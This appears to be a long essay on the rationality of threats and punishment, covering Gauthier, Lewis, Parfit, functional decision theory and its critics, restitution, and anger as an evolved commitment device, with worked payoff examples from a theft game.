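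Gauthier relied on a different account of what makes actions rational. On the usual account, an action is rational if it has the best expected results. On Gauthier's, an agent first adopts the dispositions that have the best expected results, and her actions are rational if they express those dispositions. He applied the same idea to cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that a constrained maximiser is disposed to act morally towards people with the same disposition, because this gives her the highest utility she can practically attain in dealing with them. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation brings each player 1 unit, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other would cooperate and gain that unit, while two agents who maximise at each choice would defect and get nothing.

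In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) restates his earlier condition on threats. After a threat fails, the agent asks whether making it was rational given what she knew at the time. If it was, and the situation is otherwise as she expected, she should carry out the threat. A victim who reasonably put the chance of failure at one half expected to lose 2.5 by threatening and 4 by not threatening, so she should now punish. If she realises that she already had good evidence when she made the threat that nine thieves in ten would ignore it, she should not punish.

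Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, who study conflict with game theory, object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees retaliation. Without one, they argue, the threat is empty and invites attack. This assumes the point in dispute, because Gauthier thinks a rational agent's intention can itself be the guarantee. But they do identify what he has to show, since the expected loss of 2.5 assumes that the thief believes her threat.

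### Judging the intention and the act separately

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thought most of Gauthier's paper was right but rejected the step from a rational intention to a rational act. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention and acting on it later are separate actions, and he judged each on its own merits. It can be rational to form the intention and irrational to act on it, although forming it may unfortunately cause the act.

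Lewis also thought that such cases were rare and that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised. A threat may deter because the other side fears uncontrolled rage, or because it can't tell what will happen. In the theft game, the thief stays away if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 2/3, even if the victim hasn't decided whether to punish.

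Derek Parfit defended a similar position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

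Parfit used another case directly against Gauthier. Two people share an island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has made himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats however much this harms him, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The worker can escape by making himself a threat-ignorer, someone who visibly ignores threats. This change is rational because threatening him is then useless. But suppose he is threatened anyway, through some mistake. If he ignored the threat, both would die, whereas if he gave in, he would only have to do some work. If a rational disposition made the act rational, he would be rational to ignore the threat and die, a conclusion Parfit thought plainly false.

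An objector of this kind, who Gauthier says might be Parfit, compares actions with beliefs. A false belief can be useful without being true, and the objector thinks a disposition to act irrationally can likewise be useful without making the act rational. Gauthier replies that beliefs have to meet a standard that is independent of how anyone reasons, namely truth, and that actions have no comparable standard. On his view, an agent wants her life to go well, so she should judge ways of deliberating by everything that follows from using them, including the options they open up. If a way of deliberating makes her intentions believable, that counts in its favour. He admits that the objector's position is consistent, but he thinks it strange to call a way of deliberating rational when someone who follows it perfectly does worse than she could have.

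Mark Vorobej's objection, which MacIntosh develops, is harder for Gauthier to answer because it grants that agents should choose dispositions first. Before the theft, it is best for the victim to be disposed to punish, but afterwards it is best for her to be disposed not to. If dispositions are rational only while they serve her goals, she should drop the disposition to punish as soon as it fails to deter the thief. Gauthier replies that she allowed for failure when she adopted it, so reconsidering now would count the same disadvantage twice. MacIntosh answers that her situation has changed, because the disposition might have deterred the thief when she adopted it but no longer can.

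### Gauthier's revision

By 1994, Gauthier had come to agree that when a threat fails, the agent gains new information that she should not disregard. He still thought she should sometimes act against her immediate interest to honour an earlier commitment, but now only if she expects to end up at least as well off as if she had made no such commitment.

Gauthier's main example is a pair of farmers, adapted from David Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and each of us does better if we harvest both farms together than if we work alone. You will help me only if you believe that I'll help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so I will gain nothing by returning your help. Gauthier holds that I should return it anyway, because being helped and then helping leaves me better off than harvesting alone. Likewise, he thinks you should drink the toxin,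 because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. If the only way to convince the donor were to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, ready to deliver the toxin at eight, you would do it. Gauthier thinks it would surely be rational to avoid that misery by simply deciding to drink the toxin.

Threats normally fail the new test. An agent who promises to return help has already received that help when she has to keep her promise, but she has to consider carrying out a threat only when it has failed and so brought her nothing. A victim who punishes ends at −5, whereas without a threat she would have ended at −4. So she should not punish, and since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely threaten in the first place. Gauthier noted that this undermined his own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

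Gauthier's test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose that if we harvest together, I have an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, while without your help I get 5. Promising to return your help gives me an expected 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than 5. But if I get 0, I would have been better off without the promise, so by the test I would break it. You can foresee this. You get 10 if I return your help, 0 if I don't, and 9 if you never help me. My promise therefore gives you an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than 9, so you refuse to help.

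Gauthier solves this by applying the test to policies as well as to single commitments. Suppose ten strangers in turn have a chance to rob the victim. Each can tell what she intends, but none learns how she treated the others, so she has no reputation to protect. She loses 40 without a policy of threatening, and expects to lose 5 with one that fails one time in ten. When a threat fails, she compares her results under the policy with the 40, not with the 4 she would have lost to that one thief. She therefore punishes, even if the thief is the last of the ten.

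This has a limit, which Gauthier illustrates with what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. Suppose that the victim would lose 50 by punishing and that the threat would fail once in a hundred times. Her average loss per stranger would then be 0.54, far less than the 4 she loses in a robbery. But if the threat failed even once, she would lose 54, more than if all ten strangers had robbed her. By Gauthier's test she would not carry out the threat, so she can't sincerely make it. The obvious real case is retaliation that destroys the retaliator's own country.

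The revision weakens Gauthier's argument against the usual account. He objected that perfectly rational agents, on that account, would do worse than they could, but his own agent does too, because she can't make a threat that would cut her expected loss from 4 to 0.54. He concedes that no account can guarantee the best result as judged at every point in time. Bringing in a policy doesn't answer Lewis either. After the tenth theft, a victim who punishes still loses 1 and gains nothing, whether following a policy or a single intention.

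### What the robbed victim should do

These views have different implications for the victim, assuming that she cares only about her own units, that bluffing won't work and that the game is played once:

| View | Before the theft | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Set up a device or delegate, if one is available | No choice remains |
| Kavka | Intending to punish would pay, but she can't do it while fully rational, so she may need to change herself | Punishing is irrational, though a changed self may do it |
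| Lewis and Parfit | Form the intention if she can | Do not punish |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Form the intention if it should fail less than 80 per cent of the time | Punish |
| Gauthier in 1994 | She can't sincerely threaten | Do not punish |

The main disagreement is over whether to judge an act's rationality by its own expected results or by those of the intention or policy behind it. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit judge the act by its own results, while Gauthier in 1984 judged it by those of the intention. Kavka and Lewis also disagree about whether someone can rationally form an intention that she knows it would be irrational to carry out. Kavka thinks she can't without changing herself, while Lewis thinks forming it can be rational.

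If a rational agent is one who picks the option with the highest expected value, Lewis and Parfit are right about the robbed victim. She can either lose 1 more unit or not, and neither option includes the deterrent value of her earlier intention. Gauthier is best understood as proposing to replace this definition with one that assesses whole plans. Some decision theorists similarly propose assessing policies, especially for agents whose choices others can predict.

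MacIntosh reaches Gauthier's conclusion without changing the definition. He argues that the victim should change her preferences. If wanting thieves to suffer would serve her present goals better, it is rational for her to come to want it. Suppose that before the theft she makes herself value each unit a thief loses at 0.2 of one of her own. Punishing takes 6 units from the thief, which is now worth 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 to her, and she gives up only 1 unit to do it, so she prefers to punish. Vorobej's objection no longer applies, because after the theft she has no wish to change back. By her new preferences, doing so would leave her 0.2 worse off.

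Lewis anticipated an argument like this. He wrote that if someone implants in herself a desire that doesn't fit with her other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that desire without serving her desires as a whole. A sudden compulsion to punish, whatever she lost by it, would conflict with almost everything else she wanted, but a preference with a fixed weight of 0.2 need not, because she can trade it off consistently against her other goals. The minimal account of rationality requires only that consistency. She still has to be able to change her preferences, and the thief has to be able to see that she has.

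## Whether rational agents should make threats or yield to them

Gauthier's proposal to judge whole plans closely resembles work in decision theory on agents whose choices other people can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count Gauthier among their forerunners, but their approach differs from his. They keep the rule that an agent should maximise expected value but change how she works out what would happen if she chose differently.

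### Choosing when others can predict the choice

Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does decide in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the most popular form of the expected-value rule, an agent compares what each act would cause. Her act has no effect on her twin's, so she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

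A functional decision theorist takes these steps instead:

1. She treats her choice as the output of a procedure for turning beliefs and goals into actions.
2. She asks what else depends on that output. Her twin runs the same procedure, and in other cases a predictor may have an accurate model of it.
3. For each possible output, she imagines all of those things changing together and works out the result.
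4. She makes the choice that gives the best result.

Either both twins cooperate or both defect, so she cooperates. This doesn't require her to influence her twin or the past. Two working calculators give the same answer to a sum without affecting each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a good prediction matches the later choice in much the same way.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies this idea to policies. The agent picks the rule that is best across all the situations she might meet, judged as if she didn't yet know which one she was in, and follows it even if it later requires an act that looks bad. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state their theory in terms of policies, and the difference doesn't matter for the cases below.

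In one case, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and a program that will publish it unless he sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it and sends him a blackmail letter only if she predicts that he will pay. A causal decision theorist who receives the letter would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so he pays. She can foresee this, so she sends him the letter. A functional decision theorist reasons that people who would pay get the letter and people who would refuse don't, so he refuses even if he has already received it.

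But the theory has no fixed rule against paying. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment, so he should refuse. If her error rate were above 0.1 per cent, he should pay.

By the same reasoning, a robbed victim in the theft game should sometimes punish. Let a be the chance of a theft if she is the kind of victim who punishes, and b the chance if she isn't. She expects to lose 5a in the first case and 4b in the second, so she should punish if a is less than 0.8b, even though the theft has already happened and nobody will hear what she did. When b is 1, this is the condition Gauthier gave in 1984. But if the thief would have stolen whether or not she was going to punish him, a equals b, and she only loses another unit by punishing.

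### Offers, threats and rocks

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's general conclusion about threats, that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock because it can always copy what a rock does. He makes one exception, for cases where someone will accept a loss to punish the agent for how it makes decisions.

Yudkowsky's example adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma, which leaves both players with −100 if either chooses it. The players can read each other's programs or know each other's records. *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which credits the model to Yudkowsky, describes nuclear blackmail as a rule to defect if the other player cooperates and choose Nuke otherwise. Nobody would have a reason to adopt that rule against a rock, which can't change its move. The threat exists only because the blackmailer expects the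 target to give in. So Yudkowsky thinks an agent gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not to threats.

This applies only to threats in a narrow sense, where carrying out the threat leaves the person who made it worse off than doing nothing. A bank that warns a borrower to pay his mortgage or lose his house is not making a threat of this kind. It would rather have the house than nothing, so it would repossess even if he were incapable of responding, and he would be foolish to ignore the warning.

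If nobody yielded to threats, anyone who made threats and carried them out would only lose by it. Consider an extortionist who tells strangers, "Give me 4 units, or I will give up 1 to make you lose 6," and always carries out his threat. He gains 4 from each person who yields and loses 1 on each who refuses. If a share r of them refuse, he averages 4(1 − r) − r = 4 − 5r, so extortion is profitable as long as fewer than 80 per cent refuse. It remains profitable at higher refusal rates if he can tell in advance who will yield and threatens only them.

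If fewer targets than that refuse, a target loses 6 by refusing and 4 by yielding, and her refusal mainly benefits the threatener's other targets. This is the second-order free-rider problem again. A functional decision theorist may still refuse if enough of the other targets reason as she does, because she then treats their choices as depending on the same procedure as hers.

Yudkowsky also objects to looking for ways to hurt people. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* quotes a passage from *Project Lawful*, an online novel he co-wrote, against calculating how to "pessimize a utility function", or make things as bad as possible for someone by their own standards. By this rule, the only good reason to consider how much something might hurt a person is to avoid hurting them. The rule goes further than refusing to yield, since an agent could refuse every threat and still threaten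 people weaker than herself. Self-interest supports the rule only when she deals with people who never yield, because she could profit from threatening those who do, as the extortionist does.

### Refusing some of the time

People who always refuse unfair offers lose a lot when a demand is only slightly unfair, or when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 units accepts 50 or more and rejects anything less. This gives the proposer a reason to offer 50, but if he offers 40, both get nothing. Yudkowsky's alternative, also from *Project Lawful*, is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't benefit from making it. If he demands 60 for himself, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so he would do better to offer an even split. She expects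 about 33, whereas she would get nothing by always refusing.

For any demand D above 50, she accepts with a probability just under 50/D:

| Proposer demands | Limit on the chance of accepting | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

The method also limits the damage from disagreements about fairness. If each player sincerely believes that their fair share is 60, always refusing leaves both with nothing. But a responder who thinks the proposer deserves 40 can accept his demand for 60 just under two thirds of the time. On average, he then gets about 40 and she gets about 27.

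Chicken is a more dangerous game, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves 97 per cent of the time, the aggressor expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver expects about −4, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving but much better than −100.

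The responder's refusal has to be final to deter unfair demands. Suppose the proposer can demand 90 out of 100 and, if she refuses, then offer an even split. She accepts the demand about 5/9 of the time and always accepts the even split, so he expects about 90 × 5/9 + 50 × 4/9 = 72, which is more than the 50 he would get by offering an even split first. She can prevent this by refusing later offers too, but then she will also turn down people who had a good reason to improve their offer.

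The other side also has to know about the policy. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* considers voters who wanted something from Kamala Harris. They could threaten to vote for Donald Trump unless they got it, or threaten only a 33 per cent chance of doing so. The milder threat gains them nothing if Harris responds to both the same way, or doesn't know that they exist.

### Whether refusing is a punishment

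Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is a costly punishment, and this responder even calculates how much the proposer must lose on average to make his demand unprofitable. It is hard to see how she could do that while obeying a rule against thinking about how much people will get hurt.

A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that a responder who rejects the proposer's demand only cancels his gain. He ends with nothing, just as he would if they had never met, whereas the victim in the theft game makes the thief worse off than when he started. But this reply doesn't work for chicken, where a crash leaves the aggressor at −100. It also assumes that the 100 units didn't already belong to the proposer. If they did, the responder would be destroying his property.

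So refusing some of the time is better understood as the mildest punishment that still deters unfair demands. Unlike Abreu's players, the responder has a reason to fit the penalty to the offence, because she expects some people to ask for too much by mistake.

### Who owns the 4 units

The victim in the theft game can say, "Do not take 4 from me, or I will pay 1 to cost you 6." The extortionist says, "Give me 4, or I will pay 1 to cost you 6." Measured from what happens if the target ignores the threat and nobody carries it out, the payoffs are the same in both cases:

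| What happens | Person who threatens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | +4 | −4 |
| Target ignores the threat, and nothing follows | 0 | 0 |
| Target ignores the threat, and the other carries it out | −1 | −6 |

A thief who complies with a threat of punishment gives up 4 units he could have taken, while an extortionist's target who complies gives up 4 she already has. An agent that looks only at the differences between payoffs can't tell these cases apart. It needs a baseline, meaning a prior view about who owns the 4 units, to call one threatener a punisher and the other an extortionist.

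This is a problem for Yudkowsky's advice never to respond to threats. A thief who follows it, like Parfit's threat-ignorer, will steal no matter what his victim plans to do, and can claim that he is resisting extortion. If she knows this, then according to functional decision theory she should not punish him. She then has no protection against thieves who follow the advice.

The victim wouldn't give up 1 unit to hurt a flood that carried off her property, so she threatens the thief only because she expects thieves to respond to threats. The extortionist likewise makes his threat only because he expects his targets to respond. Comparing the thief with something that can't respond, such as a rock, therefore doesn't distinguish her threat from the extortionist's.

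A standard of fairness would distinguish rejecting an unfair demand from extortion. If the proposer is entitled to only half, rejecting his demand for 60 differs from extortion because he can still get everything he is entitled to. An even split is a natural standard when two people in the same position divide a windfall, but it doesn't settle who owned something to begin with. Formal theories of bargaining usually take initial ownership as given. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most they could gain by agreeing. To apply it to the theft game, one first has to decide whether to measure gains from before the theft or after it.

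In practice, law and custom usually set the baseline. Even selfish agents benefit from sharing one, because otherwise each may impose penalties that it considers fair but the other considers extortion. But a widely shared baseline can still be bad. In Taylor's prison, for example, everyone treats setting a dial below 99 as the offence.

### Restitution in place of punishment

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* proposes that people respond to a wrong by looking for ways to repair the harm and prevent more of it, with the wrongdoer paying some or all of the cost. Suppose someone gains $100,000 in a way that costs another person $20,000, and asking first was impractical. According to the paper, the person who gained should repay the $20,000 and split the remaining $80,000 equally, since the other person could reasonably have asked for that beforehand. Both then end up $40,000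 better off.

Restitution can also be credible where punishment is not. If the robbed victim could pay 1 unit to recover the 4 taken from her, she would gain 3, even in a single encounter that nobody else would hear about. Saying she will do so is therefore a warning, like the bank's, and even someone who ignores threats should take it seriously. If recovery costs more than 4, she would lose by going through with it, so saying she will is a threat.

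Restitution is a weaker deterrent, though. If the thief has to return the 4 units and pay the 1 that recovery cost, he expects 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p, where p is the chance that she recovers them. He steals unless that chance is above 0.8, compared with 2/3 for the original penalty of 6. A critic in the discussion of the proposal points out that deterring thieves who are rarely caught requires making them pay for more than the theft that exposed them. If the authorities catch one thief in ten, a theft of 4 remains profitable until the payment exceeds 40. For a thief who had committed nine undetected thefts, the larger payment could be called restitution for those too, but someone who stole only once would have to pay the same amount. Most thieves couldn't afford it, and imprisoning them wouldn't compensate anybody.

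Some harm also can't be repaired. The author concedes that no payment makes up for the loss of an irreplaceable work of art, and the same is true of a death. The critic adds that the proposal works best in games where the parties can enforce fairness, but in real life the powerful can often avoid such enforcement. Real people also differ widely, and many do respond to threats. He thinks societies still lack effective alternatives to punishment in many cases, such as when a child verbally abuses a classmate.

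The author replies that even selfish people have reason to pay for a system that enforces good treatment, and suggests compulsory liability insurance to cover the harm people do. Insurance would compensate victims but give a deliberate thief less reason to stop. Another participant reads the proposal more modestly, as a rule to look for solutions first and punish only when nothing else would prevent a repetition, which is close to Bentham's view.

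### Threateners who ignore the target's policy

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that threateners respond to what their targets would do. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* objects that a threatener can commit to choosing Nuke even against a rock, so that nobody gains by acting like one. He will sometimes get −100 as a result, but he accepts this because the commitment convinces his other victims to surrender. Since a target's policy doesn't change his commitment, she can only give in or be nuked.

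The extortion case shows the symmetry if each side chooses a policy in advance. The extortionist's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Target refuses all threats | Target yields |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist threatens and always follows through | −1, −6 | +4, −4 |
| Extortionist makes no threats | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria between a threatener and his target. In one, he threatens and she yields. In the other, he makes no threats because she would refuse. She does better by refusing if she can fix her policy first and he adapts to it, but by yielding if he can fix his first. In the blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer adapts to the target by stipulation, since he predicts what the target will do and acts on the prediction. The target can use functional decision theory to decide how to respond to such a blackmailer, but the theory doesn't determine what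 to do when each side is trying to make the other adapt.

One side can win such a contest by becoming unable to hear the other. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* describes two people who must meet to collect a prize. One sits on a hill with a radio that can transmit but not receive, so the other spends two days climbing rocks and crossing streams to reach him. She later learns that he broke the radio on purpose.

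A defender of Yudkowsky can argue that someone who commits to ignoring refusals because he expects to profit is still responding to how people behave, so they should refuse him too. But someone who commits to ignoring threats because she expects threateners to give up is also responding to how people behave, so by the same argument threateners should not give up. Circumstances may favour one side. An extortionist's targets may be able to agree to refuse, and he loses money if more than 80 per cent of them refuse. But carrying out a few threats may frighten many later targets, much as the chain store hopes to deter competitors by fighting an early entrant.

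### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a journal, rejects functional decision theory itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer predicts people's behavior very well, though not infallibly, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who would refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but you are being blackmailed already, and you can't choose not to be. He judges the act by its own results, as Lewis and Parfit do, and admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

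Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to results, arguing that agents who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may do better because fewer people blackmail them, so an engineer designing an agent might build one that refuses. But an engineer who expected someone to punish followers of functional decision theory would build an agent that follows a different theory.

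Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair. They claim an advantage for functional decision theory only where outcomes depend on what agents do, not on how they decide. Schwarz has a counterexample that involves no punishment. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, so if the theory implied that they should not have children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under the theory he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would not have children and would avoid the misery.

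The theory also has a technical gap, because it relies on reasoning about what would happen if a fixed procedure with fixed inputs gave a different output. Such a procedure can give only one output, so this is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Schwarz says there are no good models of how to reason about this, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account their theory's main drawback. The answer seems clear enough for the twins but much less clear for a threatener and a target trying to predict each other, because each has to work out how much the other's policy would change if her own did.

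Schwarz would rather keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. This is MacIntosh's solution, except that the preference can come from the agent's designer or from evolution. A target with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. Schwarz points out that causal decision theorists with a vengeful streak seldom face blackmail either. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would choose a causal decision theorist that cares what happens to others.

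## Anger as a way of making threats believable

Schwarz's proud target and MacIntosh's altered victim both follow the usual expected-value rule, but they also want the wrongdoer to suffer. MacIntosh's victim has to give herself that desire. Most people don't have to, because being wronged makes them angry. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions can make people carry out threats that would otherwise be empty. Another economist, Robert Frank, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People will rob someone less often if they know he retaliates in anger than if they expect him to calmly weigh whether retaliating is worthwhile.

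Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a seller who receives a low offer on a house. She demands the full price, shouts and storms out of the room. If the buyer believes she would now rather lose the sale than accept less, he may pay more than he would have paid a calm seller. Her rage commits her to her threat, like Schelling's burnt bridges, but it is an emotion rather than an external constraint. Frank also claimed that such emotions evolved because they bind people in this way.

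### An angry victim in the theft game

Suppose that theft makes the victim angry, and that punishing the thief gives her satisfaction worth 1.2 units, as it does for MacIntosh's altered victim. She loses only 1 unit by punishing, so she would punish a thief, and a thief who can see this leaves her alone. She keeps the 4 units that a calm victim loses, and since no theft happens, she doesn't lose the 1 unit by punishing.

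When a victim gets satisfaction from punishing, doing so is rational by her own goals, but the satisfaction doesn't replace the units she loses. If the units are food, punishing leaves her with 5 fewer however good it feels, and her survival depends on the food. In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2002) model emotions as extra gains or losses that count only while a person is in a particular emotional state. They show that a motive for vengeance can make the outcome of a simple game more efficient.

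Her anger deters only thieves she would be willing to fight. With satisfaction worth 1.2, she would not punish a thief so strong that she would lose 2 by fighting him, so he could rob her safely. Reed and DeScioli think emotions generally depend on the balance of losses and benefits. Lizards run from a predator only when the danger of staying exceeds the benefit, and starving hunters feel less fear of dangerous prey. If anger works the same way, it cools when revenge would bring a large loss. Rage that stayed strong regardless of the loss would deter stronger thieves, but like Gauthier's apocalyptic threats, it could be ruinous if deterrence failed.

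### What the thief can see

Now suppose that angry and calm victims look alike. The angry ones then never do better than the calm ones, whatever share a of victims they make up. The thief expects to gain 4 − 6a from stealing. If a is below 2/3, he steals from everyone, and angry victims lose 5 each while calm ones lose 4. If a is above 2/3, he steals from nobody, so calm victims are as well protected as angry ones, even though they would never punish him.

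In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model*, punishers can survive even though nobody can observe anyone's preferences, because people interact within randomly formed groups. As a rough illustration, suppose that victims live in random pairs, and that thieves learn how often each pair punishes but not which member does it. An angry victim loses 5 with a calm partner, because a pair that punishes half the time deters nobody, and loses nothing with an angry partner. If a is the share of victims who are angry, an angry victim's average loss is 5(1 − a). A calm victim always loses 4, so the angry do better when a is above 1/5. Above that share anger spreads to everyone, and below it anger dies out. Punishers in the haystack model also either take over or die out, whereas people who reward kindness can survive only alongside selfish people.

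Visible anger directly helps the angry person if the thief checks for it. Suppose he can spend 0.4 to find out whether a victim is angry and then rob only the calm ones. If a is the share of angry people, he expects 4(1 − a) − 0.4. This is better than robbing everyone if a is above 0.2, and better than robbing nobody if a is below 0.9. Between those shares he robs only the calm, so anger spreads. Above 0.9 he stops checking and robs nobody. If a temper also does its owner any other harm, such as causing needless quarrels, the angry share then falls until checking is worthwhile again, and the population settles at about nine angry people to one calm. Frank also expected mixed populations, and Friedman and Singh find equilibria with both vengeful and non-vengeful people when observers sometimes make mistakes.

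*Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models how owners' willingness to fight and intruders' caution can reinforce each other. If owners differ in their willingness to fight and intruders can tell, selection favours intruders who avoid owners who are likely to fight. That makes fighting more valuable to owners, and as more owners fight, caution becomes more valuable to intruders. Ownership can last in this model even when fighting back does little or nothing to stop the theft under way.

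In the example with a checking fee, however, anger can't spread while fewer than a fifth of victims are angry, because thieves rob without checking and an angry victim only loses an extra unit. The first angry people need a sign that thieves can recognize without paying the fee. Frank suggested that signals often begin as by-products of something else. Large toads croak more deeply than small ones because of their size, and rivals can use the croak to judge whether to fight. Charles Darwin thought that emotional expressions mainly prepare the face for action. Expressions that arise for that reason can reveal a person's temper before anyone has evolved to display it.

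### Faking anger

Calm people would gain by looking angry. A calm person who mimics anger keeps her 4 units if the thief believes her, and if he robs her anyway, she saves the 1 unit that an angry victim would spend on punishing him. The thief avoids angry-looking victims only while more than two thirds of them are really angry. But mimics always do at least as well as angry people, and better whenever a theft occurs, so they should spread until an angry face no longer deters anyone.

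Frank replied that a signal can survive if it is hard to fake. Strong emotions move facial muscles that most people can't control at will, so the surest way to look ready to retaliate is to actually be ready. The signal can work even if some people fake it successfully. Suppose half of all victims are angry and the other half are calm but try to look angry. If fewer than half of those attempts succeed, more than two thirds of the victims who look angry really are, so thieves should take an angry look seriously.

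Experiments by Reed, DeScioli and their collaborators support part of this reply. An actress played the responder in an online ultimatum game over one dollar, and she sent a written demand with a short video before the proposer made an offer. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if her face was angry than if it was neutral. When she demanded half, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference on average. So an angry face can make a doubtful threat more convincing. But the actress had trained to produce that face on demand, which Frank thought most people can't do. A skilled performer can therefore fake anger convincingly, at least to strangers watching a short clip with little at stake.

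In another of their experiments, a camera recorded players' faces as they talked before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true whether or not their smiles used the muscle around the eye, which researchers treat as a sign of real feeling. So even an expression that is easy to pose can be informative, perhaps because most people don't plan to deceive.

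Leaders have also tried to look more dangerous than they were. *Emotions*, a set of course notes on behavioural economics, quotes Richard Nixon explaining to an aide his "Madman Theory", which was to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war. They fought on for years, which fits the view that such a pose is hard to make convincing, though they might have done the same if Nixon really had been willing to do anything.

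### Anger and repeated dealings

Anger may have evolved for the simpler reason that punishment usually benefited the punisher by deterring further mistreatment. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, point out that human ancestors lived among tens or at most hundreds of people. Anyone who had done wrong was likely to be around later, and letting him off could look like fear. Modern people still feel the urge to punish in anonymous encounters, where punishing can't benefit them. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* compares this with men's attraction to women who use birth control. That attraction can have evolved because it led to reproduction, even though it now also occurs where reproduction is impossible. Berger and De Silva similarly suggest that costly punishment may have evolved because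 other people could learn about it.

A habit of this kind can work better than judging each case. Suppose that punishing a thief costs the victim 1 and prevents a later theft of 4 if the two meet again. If she lets him go, she saves 1 if they never meet again but misses a net gain of 3 if they do. Letting him go is the better choice only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that they won't meet again. In a small community she could rarely be so sure, so she would lose little by getting angry every time.

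Krasnow and colleagues tested their view on onlookers, who watched one player divide money with another and could pay to reduce the divider's earnings. Onlookers who didn't know how the divider would treat them guessed from how he had treated the other player, and those guesses predicted how much they punished him. When onlookers did know, their punishment depended on how he treated them. This suggests that indignation on a stranger's behalf is partly self-protection. The finding is less informative about victims, who already know how the wrongdoer treats them.

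If anger is a habit suited to repeated dealings, a perfectly rational agent could do better by calculating when to punish, since she would not punish where there were no future dealings to protect. But if anger is a commitment, it makes her threats believable, which she can't achieve by calculating after the theft. Anger could be both, because a habit that persists in anonymous encounters also makes threats there more believable.

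A third explanation is that anger reduces the wrongdoer's advantage. In *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device*, Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) define punitive sentiment as a desire for its target to be harmed. They asked whether it evolved to recruit people to group projects or to stop free riders from doing better than contributors. If it evolved for recruitment, the people with the most to gain from a project should be the most punitive. Their results favoured the free-rider explanation. In the theft game, an unpunished thief ends 8 units ahead of his victim, and a punished one only 3 ahead. A victim who cares about that gap has a reason to punish even if it deters nobody. Price and colleagues note that the sentiment could still act as a commitment, because it moves people to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off.

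### Rigid victims and flexible thieves

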